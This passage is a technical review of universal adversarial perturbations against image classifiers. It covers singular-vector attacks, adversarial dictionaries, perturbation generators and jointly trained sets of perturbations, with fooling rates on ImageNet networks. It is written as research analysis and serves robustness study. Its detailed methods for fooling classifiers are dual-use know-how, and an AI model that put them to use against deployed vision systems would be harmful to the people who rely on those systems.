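Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a shared direction inside the network instead. For a small perturbation $v$, the change in a hidden layer's output is approximately $J(x)v$, where the Jacobian matrix $J(x)$ describes how strongly each output value responds to each pixel value. They choose one $v$ that disturbs the layer as much as possible on a batch of 64 images:

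$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty=10}\ \sum_{j=1}^{64}\|J(x_j)v\|_{10}^{10}.$$

Storing the combined matrix for an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 TB. The researchers avoid this with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Standard deep-learning software can compute these products without building the matrix.

Their best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. The number of images used to build the perturbations hardly mattered, and those built from 16 images still fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the validation set. They estimate that the 2016 algorithm needs roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates, though with 10,000 it reached about 78% on both VGG networks.

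Disturbing a hidden layer more did not always fool the network more often. On VGG-16, a pooling layer with a singular value of 1,166 gave the 52% fooling rate, while a later layer with a value of 6,283 gave 50%. Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than layers near the output. Khrulkov and Oseledets compare the patterns to features that edge-detecting layers respond to, and suggest the attack works by adding false edges. This would help explain why so many images share the direction, since a network has to detect edges in almost any photograph.

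These results concern one direction at a time, so if a direction fools a network on half of all images, we still don't know how many more the other half would need. Gupta and colleagues looked at more of the space by decomposing a matrix of image-specific perturbations for the whole MNIST test set. They conclude that most of these perturbations lie in a small subspace spanned by the first few singular vectors, although this did not hold for networks trained to resist attacks. MNIST digits are small, centred and alike, so their perturbations probably have more in common than those of ImageNet photographs.

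### How closely a subspace must match the gradients

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, study the question mathematically for two-class classifiers. They restrict perturbations to a subspace of $k$ dimensions, far fewer than the input's $d$, and prove lower bounds on the fooling rate that any such subspace achieves. The bounds hold under regularity conditions that cover ReLU networks. These conditions let them treat the decision boundary as roughly flat near each image.

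A calculation for an exactly flat boundary shows which quantities matter. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length

$$m(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

which is the image's margin. It points along the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ or directly against it. If the attacker has to stay inside a subspace $V$, only the part of the gradient that lies in $V$ is of use. Let $P_V$ be the projection onto $V$, and let

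$$a(x)=\frac{\|P_V\nabla f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

be the alignment, a number between 0 and 1. The shortest perturbation inside $V$ then has length $m(x)/a(x)$. With a Euclidean budget of ε, the subspace is enough for every image with

$$m(x)\le \varepsilon\,a(x).$$

A few dimensions can therefore suffice if most images are close to the boundary and their gradients lie largely in the same small subspace.

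The case $k=1$ corresponds to a universal perturbation, except that a one-dimensional subspace contains both $v$ and $-v$.

A random subspace is a poor choice because its alignment is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For an ImageNet picture with $d=150{,}528$, a random subspace of 100 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.026, so the attacker would need a perturbation about 39 times as long as without the restriction.

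This may explain a result that seems to be evidence against small dictionaries. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) reports that attacks confined to a subspace become less successful as its dimension falls, but that the success rate drops significantly only below about 10% of the input dimensions, or about 15,000 for an ImageNet picture. A random subspace of that size makes the required perturbation about 3.2 times as long, which a large perturbation budget allows. A dictionary of 100 atoms is far below the threshold, so it can only work if the attacker learns atoms from the network that match the gradients much better than random directions do.

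### Learning the atoms

*Adversarial Dictionary Learning* borrows its approach from sparse coding, which represents signals as sums of a few patterns from a learned collection. Frecon and colleagues choose a wrong label $t_i$ for each training image $x_i$, namely the label that the network considers second most likely. They then look for the atoms and weights that solve

$$\min_{D,\,c_1,\dots,c_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[H\big(f(x_i+Dc_i),t_i\big)+\lambda_1\|c_i\|_1+\lambda_2\|Dc_i\|_2^2\Big],\qquad \|d_m\|_2\le 1 .$$

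The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the network gives the perturbed image the label $t_i$. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero, so each image uses only a few atoms. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps the perturbation small. No atom may be longer than 1, because otherwise making the atoms longer and the weights smaller would reduce the sparsity penalty without changing the perturbations.

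The problem sets no fixed limit on the perturbations. The attacker controls their size only indirectly, through $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so the results are hard to compare with those of attacks that may change each pixel by at most, say, 10 levels.

The algorithm updates the atoms and the weights together:

1. Start with random atoms and set all weights to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the smooth part of the objective (everything except the $\lambda_1$ term) and take a step that lowers it.
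3. Shorten any atom whose length exceeds 1.
4. Move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would change sign. This takes care of the $\lambda_1$ term.
5. If the objective has not fallen enough, shorten the step. Then return to step 2.

Under smoothness assumptions, the method converges to a stationary point, as does the alternating method for shared sets. To attack a new image, the attacker keeps the atoms fixed and runs the same steps on only that image's weights.

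This version processes all training images at every step. In slides from June 2021, Frecon and colleagues add a stochastic version for larger datasets. It draws a random batch, updates the atoms from that batch, then updates the weights using the new atoms. They call the first version the one "with proofs" and the second the one "that scales".

The group first tried the method on LeNet, a small network that classified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They learned eight atoms from 128 images and tested them on another 128. The atoms showed visible spatial patterns, and individual perturbations were easy to break down into atoms. For one picture of a frog, the perturbation towards "deer" was 0.63 times one atom minus 0.78 times another. This perturbation added red and removed green where the frog was.

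### Fooling rates with different numbers of atoms

The slides also report a test of a defence on LeNet, including results without the defence for different numbers of atoms. Two atoms fooled the network on 25.8% of images, five on 56.3%, ten on 60.2%, fifteen on 46.1% and twenty on 57.8%. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 128, so each could be off by several points through chance.

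Most of the gain came between two and five atoms. The best fifteen-atom dictionary must do at least as well on the group's objective as the best ten-atom one, because five weights can stay at zero. The 14-point drop at fifteen atoms therefore suggests that the training or the search for weights stopped at a poor solution. Smaller perturbations could also explain part of the drop, since the objective rewards small size as well as success.

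The group compared the dictionary with other attacks on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the fooling rates and the size of the perturbations relative to the images. PGD, C&W and DeepFool are image-specific attacks, and the last row is the 2016 universal attack.

| Attack on ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, fooling rate | CIFAR-10, relative size | ImageNet, fooling rate | ImageNet, relative size |
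|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.7% | 0.0091 | 22.7% | 0.00054 |
| DeepFool | 74.2% | 0.0056 | 17.2% | 0.00022 |
| C&W | 74.2% | 0.032 | 3.9% | 0.00025 |
| Dictionary | 90.6% | 0.071 | 38.3% | 0.0458 |
| Universal | 77.3% | 0.747 | 100% | 1.52 |

The fooling rates are not comparable, because the perturbations differ so much in size. On ImageNet, the dictionary's perturbations had about 200 times the relative size of DeepFool's. A universal perturbation with a relative size of 1.52 is larger than the picture, so it unsurprisingly changed every label. The low rates for the image-specific attacks are also odd, because DeepFool normally continues until the label changes. A rate of 17% suggests that something in the set-up stopped it early.

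The original universal perturbations are a better comparison. They fooled six ImageNet networks on 82% to 90% of images, with a norm about 4% of an average image's. The dictionary fooled ResNet-18 on only 38.3% of images, with perturbations that were no smaller. Their relative size of 0.0458 means about 5% of the image's norm if the measure uses plain norms, or 21% if it uses squared ones, as its name (relative mean square error) suggests. The two experiments used different networks and training data, and the dictionary attack aimed for the second most likely label, which is a stricter goal than producing any wrong one. Even so, these early ImageNet figures give no reason to prefer a dictionary to a single good universal perturbation.

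The same research group later proposed LIMANS in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*. Patracone and colleagues observe that image-specific attacks work well on the network they were made for but transfer poorly to others, while universal attacks succeed less often. They model image-specific perturbations as combinations of universal directions, and offer two stochastic-gradient algorithms for learning the directions and the weights. According to their abstract, the resulting attacks succeed with high probability and transfer well in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

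Restricting perturbations to shared directions plausibly improves transfer, because a combination of a few atoms has much less room than an image-specific perturbation to exploit details of one network's response to one picture. Frecon and colleagues also report great transferability in the later version of their dictionary paper.

Whether shared directions can usefully represent any image-specific perturbation depends on how many atoms are used. A set of 150,528 independent atoms can reproduce every possible perturbation of an ImageNet picture exactly, but the atoms alone would take up about 91 GB, and we would learn nothing about the network from them. The model is informative only if it can closely approximate these perturbations with far fewer atoms. A useful test would therefore report the fooling rate at a fixed budget for, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 atoms.

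In later work, *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, two of the same researchers, Liu and Canu (2025), apply a non-linear projection to the linear combination of directions. They train the directions with a greedy algorithm. From experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report that the space learned on one network also applies to others.

A projection such as clipping can add a lot of variety. Suppose an attacker mixes two atoms, multiplies the result by a large number and clips every value to the range from −10 to 10. Nearly every value ends up at one of the two limits, so the perturbation is essentially a pattern of signs. By varying the proportions of the two atoms, the attacker can produce up to 301,056 different sign patterns for an ImageNet picture. Most of these patterns lie outside the two-dimensional space that the atoms span.

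### Why M atoms are not M perturbations

A dictionary's fooling rate is not a substitute for that of a shared set of the same size. With eight atoms and only 21 possible values for each weight, the attacker can build about 38 billion perturbations, compared with eight from a shared set of eight.

Many of the 38 billion are nearly alike, so a count overstates the difference, and a geometric estimate is more informative. Suppose the atoms are at right angles to one another, the boundaries are flat, and the directions that the images need are spread evenly over the space that the atoms span. The attacker wants to replace the dictionary with enough fixed perturbations that every image has one within 45 degrees of its ideal direction. That perturbation needs to be at most 1.41 times as long as the ideal one to cross the boundary. Four fixed perturbations are enough for two atoms, but eight atoms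 require at least 61, and a hundred require more than $10^{16}$.

Real images probably need far fewer fixed perturbations, since their directions cluster. The estimate also assumes flat boundaries and even spacing, which no ImageNet network has exactly. It still shows that the number of atoms alone is not enough to predict how many fixed perturbations would have the same effect.

At the same budget, the best dictionary of $M$ atoms must fool at least as many images as the best shared set of $M$ perturbations, because an attacker can use the shared perturbations as atoms and set one weight to 1 and the others to 0. The fooling rate of the best possible dictionary would therefore be an upper limit on the coverage of a shared set. Trained dictionaries don't provide this limit because they may be far from the best, as the ImageNet result for ResNet-18 illustrates.

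Finding the weights for the shared directions with gradients is an image-specific attack with fewer variables, whereas a perturbation from a shared set is ready to use.

### Adding perturbations for several labels

The sum has to be fitted to each image only because the attacker wants it to suit that image. In the attack on multi-label classifiers by Mahmood and Elhamifar, the sum suits the attacker's goal instead. To change all the labels in a set Ω, the attacker adds up the stored perturbations $u_k$ for those labels and clips the sum to the budget:

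$$u_\Omega=\sum_{k\in\Omega}u_k .$$

Here each label's weight is 1 if the label is under attack and 0 otherwise, so there is no search for weights. The same sum applies to every picture that contains the attacked labels.

This depends on training each perturbation with random amounts of the others added. The researchers tested the method on 100 labels from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 13 out of 255). The table shows the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded, by number of labels attacked.

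| Method | 1 label | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each combination | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Trained separately, then added | 97.6% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained separately, added with learned weights | 97.6% | 49.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained to be added | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% |

There are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 labels from 100, so the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of them. On the combinations they tested, 100 stored perturbations did almost as well as one made specially for each combination. The stored perturbations also changed only slightly more of the other labels. In successful attacks on 20 labels, they changed 1.67% of the remaining labels, compared with 1.47% for the specially made ones.

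Perturbations that succeed on their own can thus be very poor atoms. Mahmood and Elhamifar looked at the plane spanned by two separately trained perturbations and found no prominent region where both labels changed. Better weights can't fix this, since every weighted sum of the two lies in that plane. But the learned weights in the table were the same for all pictures. Weights fitted to each picture might have found some successes that don't show up in the average.

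How the random weights were drawn also mattered. A variant that trained each perturbation against the most difficult combinations it could find succeeded on only 66.7% of pictures with two labels and 32.3% with twenty. The researchers approximated the search for these combinations, so poor optimisation may explain the low success rates.

Compatible perturbations succeed less often than perturbations trained alone, especially at smaller budgets. On a single label from another dataset, NUS-WIDE, the compatible perturbations succeeded on 97.6% of pictures at a budget of 0.05, compared with 98.9% for those trained alone. At 0.03 the rates were 84.2% and 94.9%, and at 0.01 they were 38.5% and 63.5%. A perturbation that has to work in many combinations apparently needs a larger budget.

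On NUS-WIDE, perturbations computed for one recognition model, ASL, changed all five chosen labels on a second model, ML-Decoder, in 75.4% of pictures. Perturbations computed for ML-Decoder changed a single chosen label on ASL in 33.5% of pictures and all five in 0%. The researchers suggest that different models often share the regions where the combined attacks work, but on this dataset the attacks transferred well in only one direction.

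## Replacing stored perturbations with a generator network

A generator is a neural network that outputs perturbations. The attacker stores its weights and computes each perturbation when it is needed. The weights take up the same space whether the generator produces ten perturbations or ten million. A generator saves no space for a single universal perturbation, because the attacker can run it once, keep the 0.60 MB output and delete the network.

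A dictionary also turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation, but only by taking weighted sums of its atoms. A generator has non-linear layers, so its outputs don't have to lie in a small linear space.

### Universal perturbations from ten random numbers

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha et al., 2017) trains a generator whose input $z$ is a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1, with no image. The first layer expands $z$ into a small grid, and later layers enlarge the grid to 224 × 224 pixels. The last step applies tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10, so every output stays within the budget of 10.

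During training, the classifier stays fixed and only the generator's weights change. Each step draws a batch of $B$ images and $B$ random inputs, and adds one of the resulting perturbations to each image. Let $c$ be the label of the clean image and $q'_c$ the probability that the classifier still gives this label after the attack. The fooling loss is

$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c).$$

The loss is 4.6 when $q'_c=0.99$, 0.69 when $q'_c=0.5$ and 0.01 when $q'_c=0.01$. Images that the perturbation already fools add almost nothing to it, so training concentrates on the others. The cap β in Shafahi and colleagues' method has a similar effect.

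With this loss alone, the generator could ignore $z$ and output the same strong perturbation every time. The researchers therefore add a diversity loss. They pair each image $x_n$ with a second perturbation $\delta_{n'}$ from the same batch and compare the class probabilities $f$ that the classifier returns for the two versions:

$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\,f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big).$$

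Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which is large when the two lists of probabilities assign high probability to different labels. The total loss is $L_f+\lambda L_d$, with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments.

The group trained a separate generator for each of seven networks, using 10,000 images each time. The table gives the mean fooling rate of 100 random perturbations on the 50,000 validation images.

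| Network | Mean fooling rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 1.8 |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 1.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 1.6 |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 2.8 |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 2.7 |

The small standard deviations mean nearly any random input gives a working perturbation. On average, these perturbations outperform those from the 2016 algorithm on every network both groups tested except VGG-16, where they are 0.7 points behind.

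To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues count how many labels make up 95% of the classifier's predictions under attack. Increasing the weight on diversity, $\lambda$, raises this count but lowers the fooling rate. On ResNet-50, the count rose from 253 labels at $\lambda=0.1$ to 315 at $\lambda=1$ and 348 at $\lambda=10$, while the fooling rate fell from 89.0% to 86.6% and 76.3%.

Two perturbations can score well on $L_d$ by producing different wrong labels, even if they fool exactly the same images. The paper reports the average for 100 perturbations but not the share of images that at least one of them fools, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from trying several.

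The paper lists the generator's layers but not their filter sizes. With common sizes of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, the network would have about 1.6 to 4.3 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, these would take up 6 to 17 MB, the same space as 11 to 28 stored perturbations. Each further perturbation needs only its ten input numbers, or 40 bytes.

### One generator for each wrong label

Most later generators are for targeted attacks. A set of generators covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels therefore replaces 1,000 targeted perturbations, one for each target label. It does not replace the class-wise perturbations, which depend on the image's true class.

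Most of these generators also take the picture as input. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) tested generators with and without it. A generator given a fixed random pattern learns to output one universal perturbation, while one given the picture outputs a new perturbation each time. On Inception-v3, at a perturbation budget of 10, the universal version produced the chosen label on 52.0% of images, averaged over ten random targets. The version that used the picture reached 89.1%.

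The 37-point gap is the attack's gain from fitting the perturbation to each image. The more successful generator therefore no longer produces shared perturbations. It is a fast image-specific attack that replaces the usual series of gradient steps with a single forward pass, which the group measured at 0.28 milliseconds per image. Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs the classifier.

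In both versions, each generator serves one target, so an attacker who wants every ImageNet label must train a thousand. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) give the size of such a generator as 7.84 million weights. A thousand generators would take up 31.4 GB, about 52 times as much as a thousand stored perturbations, and training them would take 120 million steps.

### One generator for all thousand labels

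The survey by Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, calls generators that take a class as a further input "class-conditional". Han and colleagues' network, MAN, is an early example. It combines the picture and the target label in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe its content.
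2. The network adds the target label, written as a list of 1,000 entries with a 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere. One version, MANc, copies this list to every position of the grid and mixes it with the feature maps. The other, MANr, uses the label to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map and multiplies the map by it.
3. A decoder turns the result into the altered picture.

Each training picture gets a random target. The loss is the cross-entropy for that target plus a penalty on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. For testing, the group scaled every perturbation to a Euclidean norm of $10\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of values in the picture. For 224 × 224 pixels, this norm is about 3,880, nearly twice the limit used in the 2016 experiments.

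The group tested 5,000 validation images with ten random targets each. MANc produced the chosen label in 99.2% of cases on VGG-16 and 98.1% on ResNet-152. One generator can thus handle all thousand targets, at least at this generous budget, if the attacker trains it on the network under attack.

Transfer to other networks was much weaker. The generator trained on VGG-16 succeeded in 66.8% of cases on the similar VGG-19 but in only 2.5% on ResNet-152. Han and colleagues suspect that the large number of ImageNet categories makes it hard to produce one particular label on a network the generator wasn't trained on.

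### Twenty generators with fifty labels each

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, found that transfer gets worse when one generator has to serve many targets. They attribute this to the generator's limited capacity. For ImageNet, they divide the 1,000 labels among 20 generators, each of which takes the picture and one of its 50 assigned labels as input.

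The grouping matters because similar targets interfere with each other during training. The researchers measure how similar two classes are by comparing their weights in the classifier's last layer. They then draw the groups with a determinantal point process, a random sampling method that makes a class less likely to join a group if it resembles the classes already there.

They trained the generators on Inception-v3 and attacked six other networks at a budget of 16, with targets from all 1,000 classes. The average success rate was 29.1%, ranging from 22.9% on GoogLeNet to 37.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2. The best image-specific attack in the comparison averaged about 2.5%.

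In a separate test with eight targets, a single generator averaged 51.1% on the same six networks. The drop from 51.1% to 29.1% is consistent with the capacity explanation, but the eight targets may also have been easier than average.

Although these generators take the picture as input, much of what they add seems to be a general pattern for the target class. The group stretched the contrast of 1,000 perturbations to the full range and fed them into other networks without the pictures. DenseNet-201 gave the target class an average probability of 0.46, and ResNet-152 gave it 0.35. For perturbations from an ordinary image-specific attack, the average was below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in targeted universal perturbations.

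A generator that ignored the picture could in principle output one shared perturbation for each of the thousand labels. Yang and colleagues tried something close to this with BigGAN, which generates images from random noise and a class label, but it performed very poorly, even against the classifier used to train it. They suggest that the noise varied too little compared with real pictures. A better training method might still succeed, because Poursaeed and colleagues reached 52.0% with targeted universal perturbations, which shows that good ones exist.

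### Generator size compared with 602 MB

The table compares the storage needed to reach all 1,000 labels at 32 bits per number. The weight counts for MAN and the single-target generators come from Han and colleagues. The last row is an estimate.

| What the attacker stores | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 perturbations | 150.5 million | 602 MB |
| 1,000 single-target generators | 7,840 million | 31.4 GB |
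| One MANc generator | 10.74 million | 43 MB |
| One MANr generator | 8.55 million | 34 MB |
| 20 generators of 7.84 million weights | 156.8 million | 627 MB |

MANc takes up a fourteenth of the space of the stored perturbations. It has 2.9 million more weights than a single-target generator, or about 12 KB per label, compared with 602 KB for a stored perturbation. An attacker who needs fewer than about 57 labels would still use less space by storing perturbations instead of either version of MAN.

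Storing the perturbations at lower precision narrows the gap, and at one bit per value all thousand take up less space than either MAN generator at 32 bits. The attacker could also store the generator's weights at 8 bits, which would reduce MANr to 8.6 MB, but would have to check that the generator still works.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many weights their generators have, but they use the same type of residual network as Poursaeed and colleagues, so 7.84 million per generator is a reasonable guess. Twenty generators would save space only if each had fewer than 7.5 million weights. Their method, which transfers best to unfamiliar networks across all 1,000 labels, therefore probably saves no storage, although unlike stored perturbations, its perturbations are tailored to each picture.

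### Targets that were not in the training set

A generator that takes its target from a fixed list cannot target labels outside that list. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the label with a picture of the target. Its method, GAKer, passes this picture through an existing classifier without its last layer, then gives the generator the resulting features along with the picture being attacked.

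The training loss is the distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the target picture, plus half the distance between the features of the perturbation alone and those of the target. Because the loss does not use classes, the generator can learn a general rule for copying features from one picture into another.

The group trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, with a perturbation budget of 16. On ResNet-50, the network used in training, GAKer produced the chosen label 96.6% of the time for the 200 training classes and 41.7% of the time for the 800 new ones. A generator like Yang and colleagues' reached 0.05% on the new classes, about as often as the label appears without an attack.

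Attacks on new targets transferred to VGG-19 in 26.0% of cases and to ViT, a vision transformer, in only 1.4%. The paper's text gives 41.69% for VGG-19, but its table shows that this is the ResNet-50 result.

The 800 classes were new to the generator but not to ResNet-50, which had been trained on all 1,000 and so had useful features for them. The result doesn't show that GAKer could target an object that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise. The attacker also needs a clear picture of the target, and the group chose its test pictures from the ten in each class that were easiest for the classifier to recognise.

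GAKer took 132 hours to train on one graphics processor. Sun and colleagues estimate that training a thousand single-target generators of a 2021 type would take 13,100 hours, or about 18 months. Their figure for Yang and colleagues' approach is 370 hours, which assumes that new targets arrive in five batches and each batch requires retraining. Training for one batch takes 74 hours, less than GAKer took.

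The paper gives no weight count for GAKer. For a fixed list of targets, the attacker could compute the features in advance and delete the classifier that produced them. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per picture, so a thousand targets would add only 8 MB to the generator.

### Larger generators from 2025

The generator in *AIM* (2025) also takes a guiding picture of the target. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that representing the target label as a plain list of numbers loses the target's layout, such as the pointer on a barometer. They use Stable Diffusion 2, a network that generates pictures from text, to turn the label into a small two-dimensional grid, which they feed into the generator.

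The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 2 has roughly 870 million weights, or about 3.5 GB. An attacker with a fixed list of target labels could leave this network out and store one grid for each label. A grid has 4 × 64 × 64 values, so a thousand grids would take up 66 MB, plus the generator.

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to the picture being attacked. The original model moves the picture part of the way towards noise. A version with a small set of additional trained weights then brings it back while steering it towards the target label, and a final step clips the changes to the budget.

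With Inception-v3 as the training network and a budget of 16, Dual-Flow averaged 74.0% on six other networks, compared with 51.1% for Yang and colleagues' generator. It was slightly weaker on Inception-v3 itself, at 90.1% against 93.4%. The test covered only eight targets, so it doesn't show whether the larger network avoids the decline that Yang and colleagues saw with more labels.

The additional weights take little storage, but Chen and colleagues run the diffusion model on every picture, so the attacker has to store the whole model. Such models commonly have several hundred million weights, more than the 150.5 million values in a thousand stored perturbations.

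## How many shared perturbations ImageNet needs

Experiments on this question measure three things: the share of images that one fixed perturbation fools, the share that at least one of L perturbations fools (coverage), and the share fooled when the attacker picks one of the L for each image. A claim that five perturbations are enough therefore means little unless it specifies the target share of images (say, 95%), the limit on perturbation size, and how the attacker chooses among the five.

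### Why a single fooling rate does not settle it

As an invented example, suppose every perturbation an attacker can train fools the network on 60% of images. If the perturbations worked or failed independently of each other, all $L$ of them would fail on a fraction $0.4^L$ of images. With four perturbations, at least one would fool the network on 97.4% of images.

Now suppose that some images are harder than others. On 30% of them, each perturbation has only a 10% chance of working, and on the remaining 70% it has a chance of about 81%. The average is still 60%, but coverage becomes

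$$1-0.3\times 0.9^{L}-0.7\times 0.186^{L}.$$

| Perturbations | Coverage, all images alike | Coverage, 30% of images hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 89.5% |
| 18 | over 99.99% | 95.5% |

Three perturbations fool the classifier on nearly all the easy images. Each later one fools it on only about a tenth of the hard images that remain, so reaching a 95% fooling rate takes 18.

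More extreme cases are also consistent with each perturbation working on 60% of images. Two perturbations would cover every image if the second worked on all the images the first missed, plus some the first had already covered. If all perturbations worked on the same images, adding more would never raise coverage above 60%.

The general rule for separately trained perturbations is short. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a perturbation from a new training run fools the network on image $x$, and let $m$ be the average of $p(x)$ over all images. The expected coverage of L separate runs is

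$$1-\mathbb E\big[(1-p(x))^{L}\big]\ \le\ 1-(1-m)^{L}.$$

The right-hand side is the independence formula, and differences between images can only lower coverage below it. For L = 2, the shortfall equals the variance of $p(x)$, which is 10.7 percentage points in the example. An experimenter can therefore measure how much $p(x)$ varies between images by counting the images that two perturbations both fool, but not from the average fooling rate. Joint training can exceed the limit because it chooses perturbations that complement each other.

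### Five perturbations on all 1,000 classes

In *Cocktail Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained sets of five perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. They used the weighted objective for shared sets, but with a small selection network, SqueezeNet, predicting the weights $a_{ij}$ from the image. Training alternates between updating the perturbations and the selection network. To attack a new image, the attacker runs the selection network once and adds the perturbation with the largest predicted weight, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds.

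For comparison, the group ran ordinary universal attacks five times and trained a network to select among the five resulting perturbations. They ran every experiment with each of four loss functions: those from Shafahi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method, Cosine-UAP (another single-perturbation attack), and Mopuri and colleagues' generator. The table gives the lowest and highest fooling rates over the four losses and six networks.

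| Budget (ℓ∞) | One perturbation | Five trained separately | Five trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5–36.2% | 21.1–39.1% | 24.7–44.0% |
| 6 | 66.6–87.1% | 71.8–91.5% | 79.2–95.8% |
| 10 | 90.3–95.4% | 94.6–98.7% | 97.7–99.6% |

At the common budget of 10, five jointly trained perturbations succeeded on more than 95% of images in all 24 combinations of network and loss, and a single perturbation was enough in four of them. At a budget of 6, five perturbations reached 95% only on VGG-16, with two of the four losses. At a budget of 2, they never reached half the images. These rates depend on which perturbation the selection network chose for each image, so coverage must be at least as high. But the gap at a budget of 2 is too large for those choices alone to explain, unless the selection network was very poor.

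Five perturbations take up 3.0 MB. The selection network takes up about the same amount, since a SqueezeNet with five outputs instead of the usual 1,000 has roughly 0.7 million weights, down from about 1.2 million.

Two of the six networks, ViT and LeViT, use the transformer design. Wang and colleagues' genetic algorithm had lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy much less than ResNet-50's, which left open whether transformers resist universal perturbations. A single perturbation computed with gradients, at a budget of 10, fooled ViT on 94.3% to 95.2% of images, slightly more than the 91.1% to 94.6% for ResNet-50. Undefended transformers therefore don't seem to need a larger set of perturbations.

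The sets also did better than some attacks that make a new perturbation for every picture. On ResNet-50 at a budget of 6, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator fooled the network on 84.2% of images, while the five jointly trained perturbations reached 87.6% with Shafahi and colleagues' loss. Li and colleagues suggest that choosing among five good perturbations is easier to learn than producing 150,528 suitable values. This comparison is weak evidence about image-specific attacks in general, because those that compute gradients for each picture are much stronger than a generator, especially at small budgets.

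Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) published a longer version of the work, *Boosting Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They added two newer transformer-based networks, Swin-T and MaxViT-T, and trained sets whose members use five different loss functions. These mixed sets fooled the eight networks on 31.3% to 47.5% of images at a budget of 2, 87.2% to 96.3% at 6, and 99.3% to 99.7% at 10. On ResNet-50 at a budget of 6, the mixed set reached 89.4%, only 1.8 points above the best set with a single loss.

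The 2025 paper describes the attacked networks as trained on the same 10,000-image sample, which would make them poor classifiers and easy to attack. This description is probably a mistake, because nearly all the paper's figures for the six original networks match those from 2024, when the group used networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

The longer paper also introduces a faster way to train larger sets. The 2024 algorithm runs the attacked network on every image with every perturbation, so its training time grows in proportion to L. The new algorithm mixes all the perturbations that share a loss function, using random weights that depend on the selection network's output, and runs the attacked network once on the image with the mixture. Early in training, the weights are spread over several perturbations, but they gradually concentrate until nearly all the weight is on one, as in the real attack.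 The number of runs depends on the number of loss functions, so extra perturbations add little training time.

### How much the perturbations overlap

To see why joint training helps, Li and colleagues trained sets of three for ResNet-50 at a budget of 6 and counted which validation images each member fooled. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sets of images that two perturbations fool, their diversity is

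$$D=1-\frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}.$$

$D$ is 0 when both perturbations fool the same images and 1 when they fool none in common. The pair's coverage is $(r_1+r_2)/(2-D)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two fooling rates. The table applies this formula to the group's averages.

| Loss function | Training | Average fooling rate | Diversity | Coverage of two (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
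| Shafahi and colleagues | Separate | 73.8% | 0.06 | 76% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Joint | 71.9% | 0.30 | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Separate | 72.3% | 0.08 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Joint | 69.7% | 0.29 | 82% |
| Cosine-UAP | Separate | 66.9% | 0.12 | 71% |
| Cosine-UAP | Joint | 66.2% | 0.32 | 79% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Separate | 68.7% | 0.17 | 75% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Joint | 67.3% | 0.28 | 78% |

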